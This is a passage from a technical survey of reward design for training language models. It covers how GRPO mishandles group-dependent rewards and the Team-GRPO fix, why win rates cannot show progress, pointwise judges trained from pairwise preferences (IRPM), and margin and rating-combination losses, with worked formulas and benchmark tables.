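Tournaments were faster than comparing every pair but much slower than scoring each report separately. The first epoch of training took 68 hours with three tournaments of pairs, 89 hours with all pairs and an average of 11 hours with separate scores. With a single tournament it still took 60 hours, although a tournament needs one fewer call than scoring each report once.

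### Subtracting the mean can change the goal

In a tournament, the developer intends the reports to compete. Other rewards depend on the group because the developer wants the outputs to work well together, for example by covering several good answers instead of repeating one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with these rewards, GRPO optimizes a different objective from the one the reward describes.

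Subtracting a baseline normally reduces noise without changing the average update. This holds for the mean of the other outputs' rewards if those rewards don't depend on output y. But if y's presence changes them, it also changes the mean that GRPO subtracts from y's reward.

Gao and colleagues split the contribution of an output y into two parts. Its own value, own(y), is the average reward that y receives across the groups it could appear in. Its effect on the others, ext(y), is the average total reward of the other K − 1 outputs when y is in the group. If the goal is the highest average reward for the whole group, the two parts count equally, and the update should follow own(y) + ext(y).

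For simplicity, they first analyse GRPO without the standard deviation. The advantage of output k is then its reward minus the mean, which can be rewritten as:

rₖ − mean = ((K − 1)/K) × [rₖ − (sum of the other rewards)/(K − 1)]

Averaging over all the groups that contain y gives:

((K − 1)/K) × [own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1)]

The factor in front changes only the size of the update. Inside the brackets, ext(y), the effect on the other outputs' rewards, has a weight of −1/(K − 1) when it should be +1. The weight is −1 for two outputs, −1/3 for four and −1/7 for eight. GRPO therefore penalises an output for raising the others' rewards and favours one that lowers them. When outputs are scored independently, ext(y) is the same for every output, so its weight doesn't matter.

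As the group grows, the weight approaches zero but never becomes positive. A developer who subtracted a constant instead of the group's mean would get a weight of exactly zero, so only an output's own reward would count towards its objective. Gao and colleagues accept that some developers may want this, but point out that nobody is likely to want a negative weight.

### Two equally good answers

Take a reward that multiplies an output's quality q by a bonus for being different:

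r = q(1 + λD)

D is the output's average distance from the others, ranging from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for completely different ones, and λ sets the size of the bonus. DARLING, a 2025 method for training varied outputs, uses this form of reward.

Suppose λ is 2 and the policy produces two outputs of quality 0.8. If they are different, each gets a reward of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If they are identical, each gets 0.8. The total reward is three times as large when the outputs differ, but GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero in both cases because the two rewards within each group are equal.

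If the qualities differ, the first output's advantage is:

A₁ = ½(q₁ − q₂)(1 + λD)

If two outputs have qualities of 0.8 and 0.7, the better one gets an advantage of 0.05 when they are nearly identical and 0.15 when they are completely different. The weaker one gets −0.05 or −0.15. So a good alternative that scores slightly lower is penalized three times as much for being completely different, and increasing λ makes this worse.

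Larger groups preserve some of the bonus. With a simple bonus based on the distance between pairs, an output that differs from the others raises their total reward by as much as its own. The correct update therefore counts the bonus twice, while GRPO counts it 1 − 1/(K − 1) times in a group of K outputs. GRPO keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of the bonus, which is zero for two outputs, 33% for four and 43% for eight, and is always less than half.

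A developer can compensate for this by raising λ, for example to three times its intended value for groups of four. This doesn't fully correct DARLING's reward, because an output's bonus depends on its own quality, while its effect on the other outputs' bonuses depends on their quality. In Gao and colleagues' calculations with varying quality and distance, the best λ they tried achieved an average of 11% of the possible reward with two outputs, 89% with four and 96% with eight. Tuning λ may therefore be a reasonable fix for typical groups of eight or more.

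Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help either. With two outputs, as Vojnovic and Yun found, it leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards, which doesn't show whether the outputs are varied. With more outputs, it changes the result in ways that no simple formula describes.

### Rewarding an output for what it adds to the group

Gao and colleagues' alternative, Team-GRPO, compares the group's total reward with and without each output:

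Aₖ = R(group) − (K/(K − 1)) × R(group without output k)

R is the total reward, recalculated as if the remaining outputs were the whole group. The factor K/(K − 1) makes up for the missing output.

For example, suppose two identical outputs have a quality of 0.9 and a third, completely different one has a quality of 0.6. With λ still at 2, each duplicate is at an average distance of 0.5 and gets a reward of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The third output gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Because all three rewards are equal, every output's advantage in GRPO is zero, and the rewards provide no training signal.

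The group's total is 5.4. Without the different output, the two duplicates would lose their whole bonus and total 1.8, so the different output's advantage is 5.4 − 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7. Without one of the duplicates, the total would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.5, so each duplicate's advantage is 5.4 − 1.5 × 4.5 = −1.35. The policy becomes more likely to produce the different output and less likely to produce the duplicated one.

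With only two outputs, removing one leaves nothing to measure the other's distance from. To score each output in this case, Team-GRPO adds the two rewards and subtracts an estimate of the usual total, based on the other output and the rest of the batch. In the earlier example, two different answers have a total of 4.8 and two identical ones 1.6. If the estimate is 3.2, both outputs get 1.6 when they differ and −1.6 when they are identical, so the policy can now learn to vary its answers.

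The same formula works when the reward depends on the group as a whole. Suppose a developer wants at least one of eight attempts at a problem to succeed, and gives all eight a reward of 1 if any does. Their rewards are always equal, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing. Team-GRPO gives an advantage of 8 to a lone success and 0 to the seven failures. If two attempts succeed, the group would still succeed with either one removed, so all eight get 0.

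For rewards built from pairwise distances, Team-GRPO needs no extra judge calls, because the distances between the remaining outputs are already known. A judge that scores the group as a whole has to score it again with each output removed, which takes K more calls for a group of K outputs. Team-GRPO's updates are also noisier. In Gao and colleagues' calculations for groups of four or more, the variance of these updates was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of the ordinary method at the same scale. Using more prompts per update reduces this noise but doesn't remove GRPO's error.

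R2QRec instead avoids the problem by having the policy write five queries as one output and rewarding them for how well they work together. The reward therefore depends on nothing outside that output, so subtracting the mean is harmless. However, all five queries share one advantage, so a useless query gets as much credit as a good one.

### Matching the range of human opinion

A policy meant to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population needs a reward that depends on several outputs, because a single answer can't show a distribution. Gao and colleagues gave each answer y a reward of 2t(y) minus the share of the other outputs that gave the same answer, where t(y) is the proportion of people who chose y. The average reward is highest when the policy gives each answer as often as people do.

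Suppose 60% of people answer yes and 40% answer no. If a group of two outputs contains one of each, the rewards are 1.2 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no", so GRPO makes "yes" more likely. If both outputs are the same, the rewards tie and the policy doesn't change. Updates therefore only ever make "yes" more likely, and the policy ends up answering yes every time. By Gao and colleagues' formula, larger groups would bring the policy closer to 60% yes but never all the way. It would settle on 80% with groups of four, 73% with groups of eight and about 70% with very large groups.

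They tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the distribution of answers in many countries. The model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The table shows the squared error between the model's distribution and the real one on 510 new questions. Before training, the error was 0.20.

| Method | Two outputs | Four outputs | Eight outputs |
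| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With groups of two, GRPO raised the error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO reduced it to 0.08. After GRPO training, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer on 97% of the test items. Subtracting a baseline that didn't depend on the group gave an error of 0.13, so in this case GRPO's usual method of reducing noise was worse than not using it.

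The collapse happens only with groups of two, but in larger groups GRPO's error was still more than twice Team-GRPO's. Poly-EPO, another 2026 method that rewards sets of outputs, also achieved low errors, 0.08 with groups of four and 0.07 with groups of eight, but it can't use groups of two for this task.

The theory's predictions were accurate in a simpler task with four possible answers, where Gao and colleagues could read the policy's exact probabilities. They predicted the final policy for twelve training runs, and in every run the total difference between the predicted and actual probabilities was below 0.02.

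### More varied answers, or a better first answer?

Gao and colleagues also trained the model on open-ended prompts with the quality-and-distance reward from the earlier example. They then scored ten outputs per prompt with NoveltyBench, which counts how many are really different. Its utility score adds up the quality of the outputs that differ from earlier ones, giving less weight to later outputs. The table shows averages over three training runs.

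| Model | Utility | Different answers out of ten | Quality of the first answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the outputs less varied even though the reward included a bonus for variety. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model gave 23 in seven of ten outputs, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. Doubling λ from 1 to 2 reduced GRPO's average number of different answers from 3.19 to 2.65, as the formula for two outputs predicts.

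With groups of eight, Team-GRPO's advantage was smaller but still clear. The reward model used in training and the benchmark's scorer came from the same family, so Gao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 group and score outputs for 100 of the prompts. Team-GRPO scored higher on both utility and variety in this check too.

Team-GRPO's answers were more varied, but its first answer scored lower than GRPO's at both group sizes, and the Claude judge gave the same result. Someone who reads only one answer would therefore be slightly better off, on average, with the GRPO model. Team-GRPO is better for someone who wants ten ideas, or for a developer who doesn't want thousands of users to receive the same idea.

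### Why win rates can't show progress

Win rates are a special case because their total is fixed. If a judge compares every pair in a group of K outputs and picks a winner each time, there are K(K − 1)/2 wins in total. Each output's reward is its number of wins divided by K − 1, so the rewards always add up to K/2 and average 50%.

This means that whatever an output gains, the others lose, and ext(y) equals K/2 − own(y). Putting this into the brackets of GRPO's formula gives:

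own(y) − (K/2 − own(y))/(K − 1) = (K/(K − 1)) × own(y) − a constant

The factor (K − 1)/K in front of the brackets cancels K/(K − 1), which leaves own(y) − ½. The negative weight is therefore harmless here, and GRPO makes outputs more likely if they win more than half their comparisons on average.

Win rates would give Team-GRPO no training signal. A group's win rates always total K/2, so no change to the policy can raise the total. Without a given output, the total is (K − 1)/2, and multiplying that by K/(K − 1) gives K/2 again, so every advantage is zero. A developer who wants each output to be as good as possible should therefore let the outputs compete, and use Team-GRPO only when the group's total reward measures something worth increasing.

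The fixed total also means that win rates can't show whether training is working. Suppose a model's eight reports deserve scores between 1 and 3 at the start of training and between 7 and 9 at the end. Their average win rate is 50% both times, and it would still be 50% if the reports had become worse. Tournament points have the same limit, since a knockout among eight reports always awards seven points in total. Of the two parts of Yang and colleagues' reward, only the point for correct formatting can increase for all eight reports at once, so they ignored the tournament rewards and judged progress by scores from Deep Research Bench.

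## How can pointwise, pairwise and groupwise rewards be combined?

Separate scores, unlike win rates, can show whether a policy is improving, but comparisons are often easier to collect. Developers therefore combine the different kinds of reward. They can train a judge on pairs of outputs and have it score one output at a time, use ratings and comparisons in the same loss, or make a reward depend on several inputs and several outputs at once.

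### Learning from pairs, scoring one output

The standard reward model already learns from pairs and scores single outputs. Training on pairs is harder for a judge that writes its assessment as text, because the Bradley–Terry loss needs a score that changes smoothly with the model's weights, and a written "7" doesn't.

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, use reinforcement learning instead. Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling (IRPM) starts with a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected one, and treats the judge as the policy:

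1. The judge reads the chosen output alone and writes a critique and a score from 0 to 10. It does this four times, with some randomness.
2. It does the same for the rejected output.
3. Each judgement of the chosen output earns 1 if its score is above the rejected output's mean score, and −1 otherwise. Each judgement of the rejected output earns 1 if its score is below the chosen output's mean.
4. A judgement in the wrong format loses 0.5.
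5. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages, separately for each group of four, and updates the judge.

For example:

| Output | Scores | Mean of the other group | Rewards | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 5.5 | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| Rejected | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 6.5 | −1, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |

The judge becomes less likely to write the critiques that led to a 5 for the chosen output and a 7 for the rejected one. If all four judgements in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero. This is harmless when all four are right, but when all four score the rejected output higher, the judge learns nothing from the mistake.

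The rewards ignore how far a score clears the mean. Song, Xie and colleagues also tried rewarding each judgement with its average Bradley–Terry probability against the other group, but training collapsed. If the rejected output always scores 5, scoring the chosen output 7 gives a reward of 0.88 and scoring it 10 gives 0.99, so the judge always gains by exaggerating the difference. GRPO makes this worse, because dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences in reward into large advantages. Bai and colleagues found that the same kind of reward pushed their image judge's scores towards the two ends of the scale.

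### Is the pointwise judge as good?

Song, Xie and colleagues trained several models from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 human preferences. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors and is unaffected by style.

| Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (prompted pointwise judge) | 76.8% | 68.9% | 72.9% |
| Squared error | 70.7% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
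| Pairwise judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| IRPM | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

IRPM nearly matched the pairwise judge on average, but its 3.5-point lead on JudgeBench comes from 350 pairs and could be chance, while the pairwise judge's 4.7-point lead on RM-Bench comes from about 4,000 samples. With the smaller Qwen3-8B and an equal number of sampled judgements in training, the pairwise judge led in all three settings, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. The pointwise judge is therefore probably slightly less accurate than the pairwise one.

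The squared-error result isn't a fair test of ratings, because the dataset records how strongly one output was preferred over another, not a separate rating for each output. The critiques did seem to help. An 8-billion-parameter IRPM judge that wrote critiques before scoring averaged 74.0%, compared with 71.6% for one that wrote only scores.

Averaging eight judgements per output raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, close to the 81.8% of the best pairwise judge in the comparison. But judging eight outputs eight times each takes 64 calls, more than the 56 needed to compare every pair in both orders.

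IRPM takes less time than a pairwise judge because it makes one judgement per output. The table shows the time for each stage on the same hardware, with RM-R1 as the pairwise judge.

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 59 hours |
| RM-R1 | 60 hours | 108 hours | 168 hours |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 129 hours |

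IRPM takes 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saves 61 hours each time a developer uses it to train a policy. The ordinary reward model still takes much less time than either, but it can't produce explanations for its scores.

Song, Xie and colleagues also used the judges to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with IRPM. Accuracy was lower with RRM, a pairwise judge, even though RRM made 32 comparisons per prompt and IRPM made only eight judgements. They report a lead over RM-R1 only when IRPM averaged four judgements per output, which raised accuracy to 56.6% but used as much compute as the pairwise judges did. The reward models had learned from different datasets, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of scoring outputs separately.

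### What the scores still don't mean

Song, Xie and colleagues describe IRPM's scores as comparable across candidate sets, which is true in the sense that an output keeps its score when the other outputs change. But training compares only outputs for the same prompt, so it leaves each prompt's offset undetermined, as the Bradley–Terry loss does.

The judge's instructions define a score of 8 to 10 as excellent and one below 1 as a critical failure. These definitions give the scores some meaning from the start, but the training reward doesn't measure whether the judge follows them. The preferences can't supply the detail in a score of 7.5 either, because each one records only which output was better and roughly by how much. The rest of the score's meaning comes from what the judge learned before this training.

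### Teaching the scale before the comparisons

Bai and colleagues teach their image judge the scale first. Their recipe has three stages:

1. Train the judge on about 48,000 images with written assessments. For each image, the judge learns to write a checklist suited to the request, answer each item yes or no, summarise the answers and give a score.
2. Train it further on about 4,000 pairs. The judge assesses each image in a pair eight times without seeing the other, and an assessment earns 1 if its score is on the right side of the other image's mean by more than a set margin, or 0 otherwise.
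3. Use the finished judge to score single images while training an image generator.

The second stage closely resembles IRPM, except that GRPO computes the advantages over all 16 assessments together. Suppose the judge is right in all eight assessments of the better image and in seven of the eight assessments of the worse one. IRPM would give the first eight an advantage of zero, while Bai and colleagues' method would still reinforce them.

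The table shows accuracy after each stage. For image generation, it leaves out pairs where the judge gave both images the same score.

| Training | Generation, GenAI | Generation, MMRB2 | Editing, MMRB2 | Editing, EditReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.9% | 59.4% | 30.9% | 33.8% |
| Scores | 70.1% | 65.8% | 53.0% | 67.8% |
| Scores, then pairs | 71.2% | 67.9% | 58.2% | 71.3% |

Most of the improvement came from training on scores. Training on pairs added 1.1 to 5.2 points, but the gains on the two generation benchmarks fall to 0.7 and 1.1 points if ties count as half right. For editing, Bai and colleagues built the pairs from data they had prepared for the first stage. If the higher-scoring image won each pair, the pairs contained no new judgements, and the gain came from emphasising differences already in that data.

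Starting with scores gives the judge a fixed scale, but the scale can shift in the second stage because the preference rewards used there also let each request's offset drift. A penalty for moving away from the first-stage judge probably limits this drift, though Bai and colleagues didn't measure it. They compared the spread of the scores produced by their reward and the Bradley–Terry reward, but not the accuracy of the two rewards.

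Training with the judge's rewards raised the score of BAGEL, an open image generator, from 3.37 to 3.91 on an image-editing benchmark. A stronger generator scored 4.52 when trained with the 9-billion-parameter judge and 4.51 with EditScore, a specialised 72-billion-parameter judge. Bai and colleagues chose pointwise rewards partly because pairwise judges often changed their verdicts when the images swapped places. They didn't train a generator with pairwise rewards, so it is untested whether pointwise rewards produce a better generator.

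### Adding the strength of a preference

If annotators have rated both outputs in a pair, the developer can put the difference between the ratings into the Bradley–Terry loss as a margin, m:

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m)

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred output a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. Without a margin, the loss is 0.313. If annotators rated the outputs 5 and 4, the margin is 1 and the loss rises to 0.693. If they rated them 5 and 2, the margin is 3 and the loss is 2.127, so training pushes the scores apart much harder.

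*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) traces the margin to Meta's Llama 2 and describes two alternatives. One multiplies the loss by a weight, such as 3 for a strong preference and 1 for a weak one. The other replaces the certain label with a probability, such as 95% for a strong preference and 65% for a weak one. The table compares them using the same scores, 2 and 1.

| Method | Loss, weak preference | Loss, strong preference | Gap with the lowest loss |
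| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss | 0.313 | 0.313 | None |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.693 | 2.127 | None |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | 0.313 | 0.940 | None |
| Probability of 65% or 95% | 0.663 | 0.363 | 0.6 or 2.9 |

Only the probabilities give each pair a target gap between its scores. With a margin or a weight, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, so the strength of the preference affects only the size of the updates that widen the gap.

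*Beyond Binary Preferences* criticises all three methods because developers choose the numbers by hand, without a model of how people decide that one output is "much better" than another. It favours ordinal regression, which can learn from the data how large a gap each label represents.

"Margin" can also mean a weight that multiplies the loss, as in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). The weight is 10 for a good output against a bad one, 3 for outputs one quality level apart and 1 for outputs at the same level. Two good outputs therefore get the same weight as two bad ones, so the loss discards the labels' information about which pair is better. An ordinary margin also discards this information, because ratings of 5 and 4 give the same margin as ratings of 2 and 1. Both methods can recover the strength of a preference but not the prompt's offset.

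In a small test of margins for IRPM, Song, Xie and colleagues required scores to exceed the other group's mean by an extra point when annotators had called the chosen output "much better". This raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy from 72.9% to 74.0%, a gain that may be noise. Removing the weakest preferences from the training data had already raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, so choosing which pairs to keep may matter more than adding a margin.

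### Do ratings still help once there are pairs?

Comparisons collected separately from ratings can add information that pairs made from those ratings can't. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) adds such comparisons to HelpSteer2's ratings. It compares regression with Bradley–Terry training and also combines the two. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's later experiments with HelpSteer2's labels, ratings had a clear advantage only for choosing outputs across prompts.

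Even without new information, turning ratings into pairs can help a model learn. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, cite experiments in which it improved mathematical reasoning and the ordering of speech recordings by quality, and others, on Atari games, in which it gave no consistent benefit. To explain the mixed results, they split the true reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x)

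The model can learn f, but b depends only on the prompt and may not follow any pattern the model can represent. For example, b could reflect how strict that prompt's annotator was. Suppose a strict annotator rates one prompt's two outputs 2 and 1, and a generous annotator rates another prompt's two outputs 5 and 4. The difference is 1 for both prompts because subtracting one rating from the other cancels b.

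Lee and colleagues compared squared error on ratings with squared error on differences between ratings. When the model chooses from a finite set of reward functions, their error bound for ratings includes a term caused by b that doesn't shrink with more data, while their bound for differences has no such term. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, neither method is always better. Using differences removes the bias from b but can make the estimates noisier, because two outputs with nearly the same features provide little information about the weights when compared.

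They aim to pick good outputs for each prompt, so b is only a nuisance to them. But b may be what matters to a developer filtering data across prompts, if it reflects real differences in quality and not the annotators' strictness.

As shown earlier, squared error is the sum of two parts, one for errors in the differences between a prompt's outputs and one for the error in their average level. The squared-difference loss, averaged over all pairs, equals the first part multiplied by 2n/(n − 1), where n is the number of outputs. With four outputs, adding this loss to ordinary squared error makes errors in the differences count about 3.7 times as much as before, while an error in the level counts the same. The combination adds no information, and a developer could get the same effect by weighting the two parts of squared error directly.

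*Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) combines a pointwise squared-error loss with the pairwise Bradley–Terry loss to score bidding strategies for online advertising. The paper justifies this combination on the grounds that a strategy's measured quality has the same meaning in every case, whereas human ratings can be subjective.

Squared error corrects the overall level of the rewards, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain, but the two terms affect the gap between rewards differently. If two outputs have ratings of 4 and 3, squared error is lowest when their rewards differ by 1, while the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Adding the average squared error to the Bradley–Terry loss with equal weights gives a total that is lowest at a gap of about 1.4.

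The rating term restores a common scale only if the annotators had one.

### Combining the two axes

The input axis can also vary independently of the computation or training axis. The table uses Ai, Dou and Zhang's classification and gives one method for each combination.

| Input | Pointwise computation or training | Pairwise computation or training | Groupwise computation or training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
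| Pointwise | Squared error on ratings | IRPM | Tournament-GRPO (groups of four) |
| Groupwise | RLCF | Joint Preference Optimization | No clear example |

IRPM is in the pairwise column because of how it is trained, although the trained judge scores one output at a time. RLCF isn't in the last cell because its reward is groupwise only in its inputs, and none of the other methods discussed so far clearly fits there either.

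The nearest case may be how Bai and colleagues scaled advantages when training some of their image generators. They divided each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch instead of across the group for one prompt. An image's advantage then depends on images for other prompts, but only through a shared scaling factor, not through a comparison of its quality with theirs.

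For a fully groupwise reward, a judge could read one summary of each of four similar news reports and score how well the set helped a reader choose between the reports. Replacing any one summary could then change the score for all four. Eight summaries of each report would give 4,096 possible sets, far too many to judge. The developer could instead form eight sets at random, using each summary once, and give every summary its set's score.

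GRPO could then compare the eight summaries of each report. Because they belong to different sets, changing one wouldn't affect the others' rewards, so subtracting their mean wouldn't cause the problem that Gao and colleagues identified. But each summary's reward would depend heavily on the three summaries it happened to be grouped with, and a useless summary in a good set would get full credit. Judging more sets would reduce this noise but require more calls.

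Such a reward still wouldn't ensure accuracy, because four summaries with different invented details could be easy to tell apart. The developer could also use a pointwise score for accuracy, but the result would depend on how the two scores are combined. Suppose an accurate but generic summary gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for distinctiveness, while one with an invented detail gets 0.4 and 1.0. Adding the scores gives both summaries 1.4, so the reward doesn't favor the accurate one. Multiplying them gives 0.45 and 0.40, which puts the accurate summary slightly ahead. Requiring a minimum accuracy score would exclude the summary with the invented detail more reliably, provided that a given score indicates the same level of accuracy for every report.
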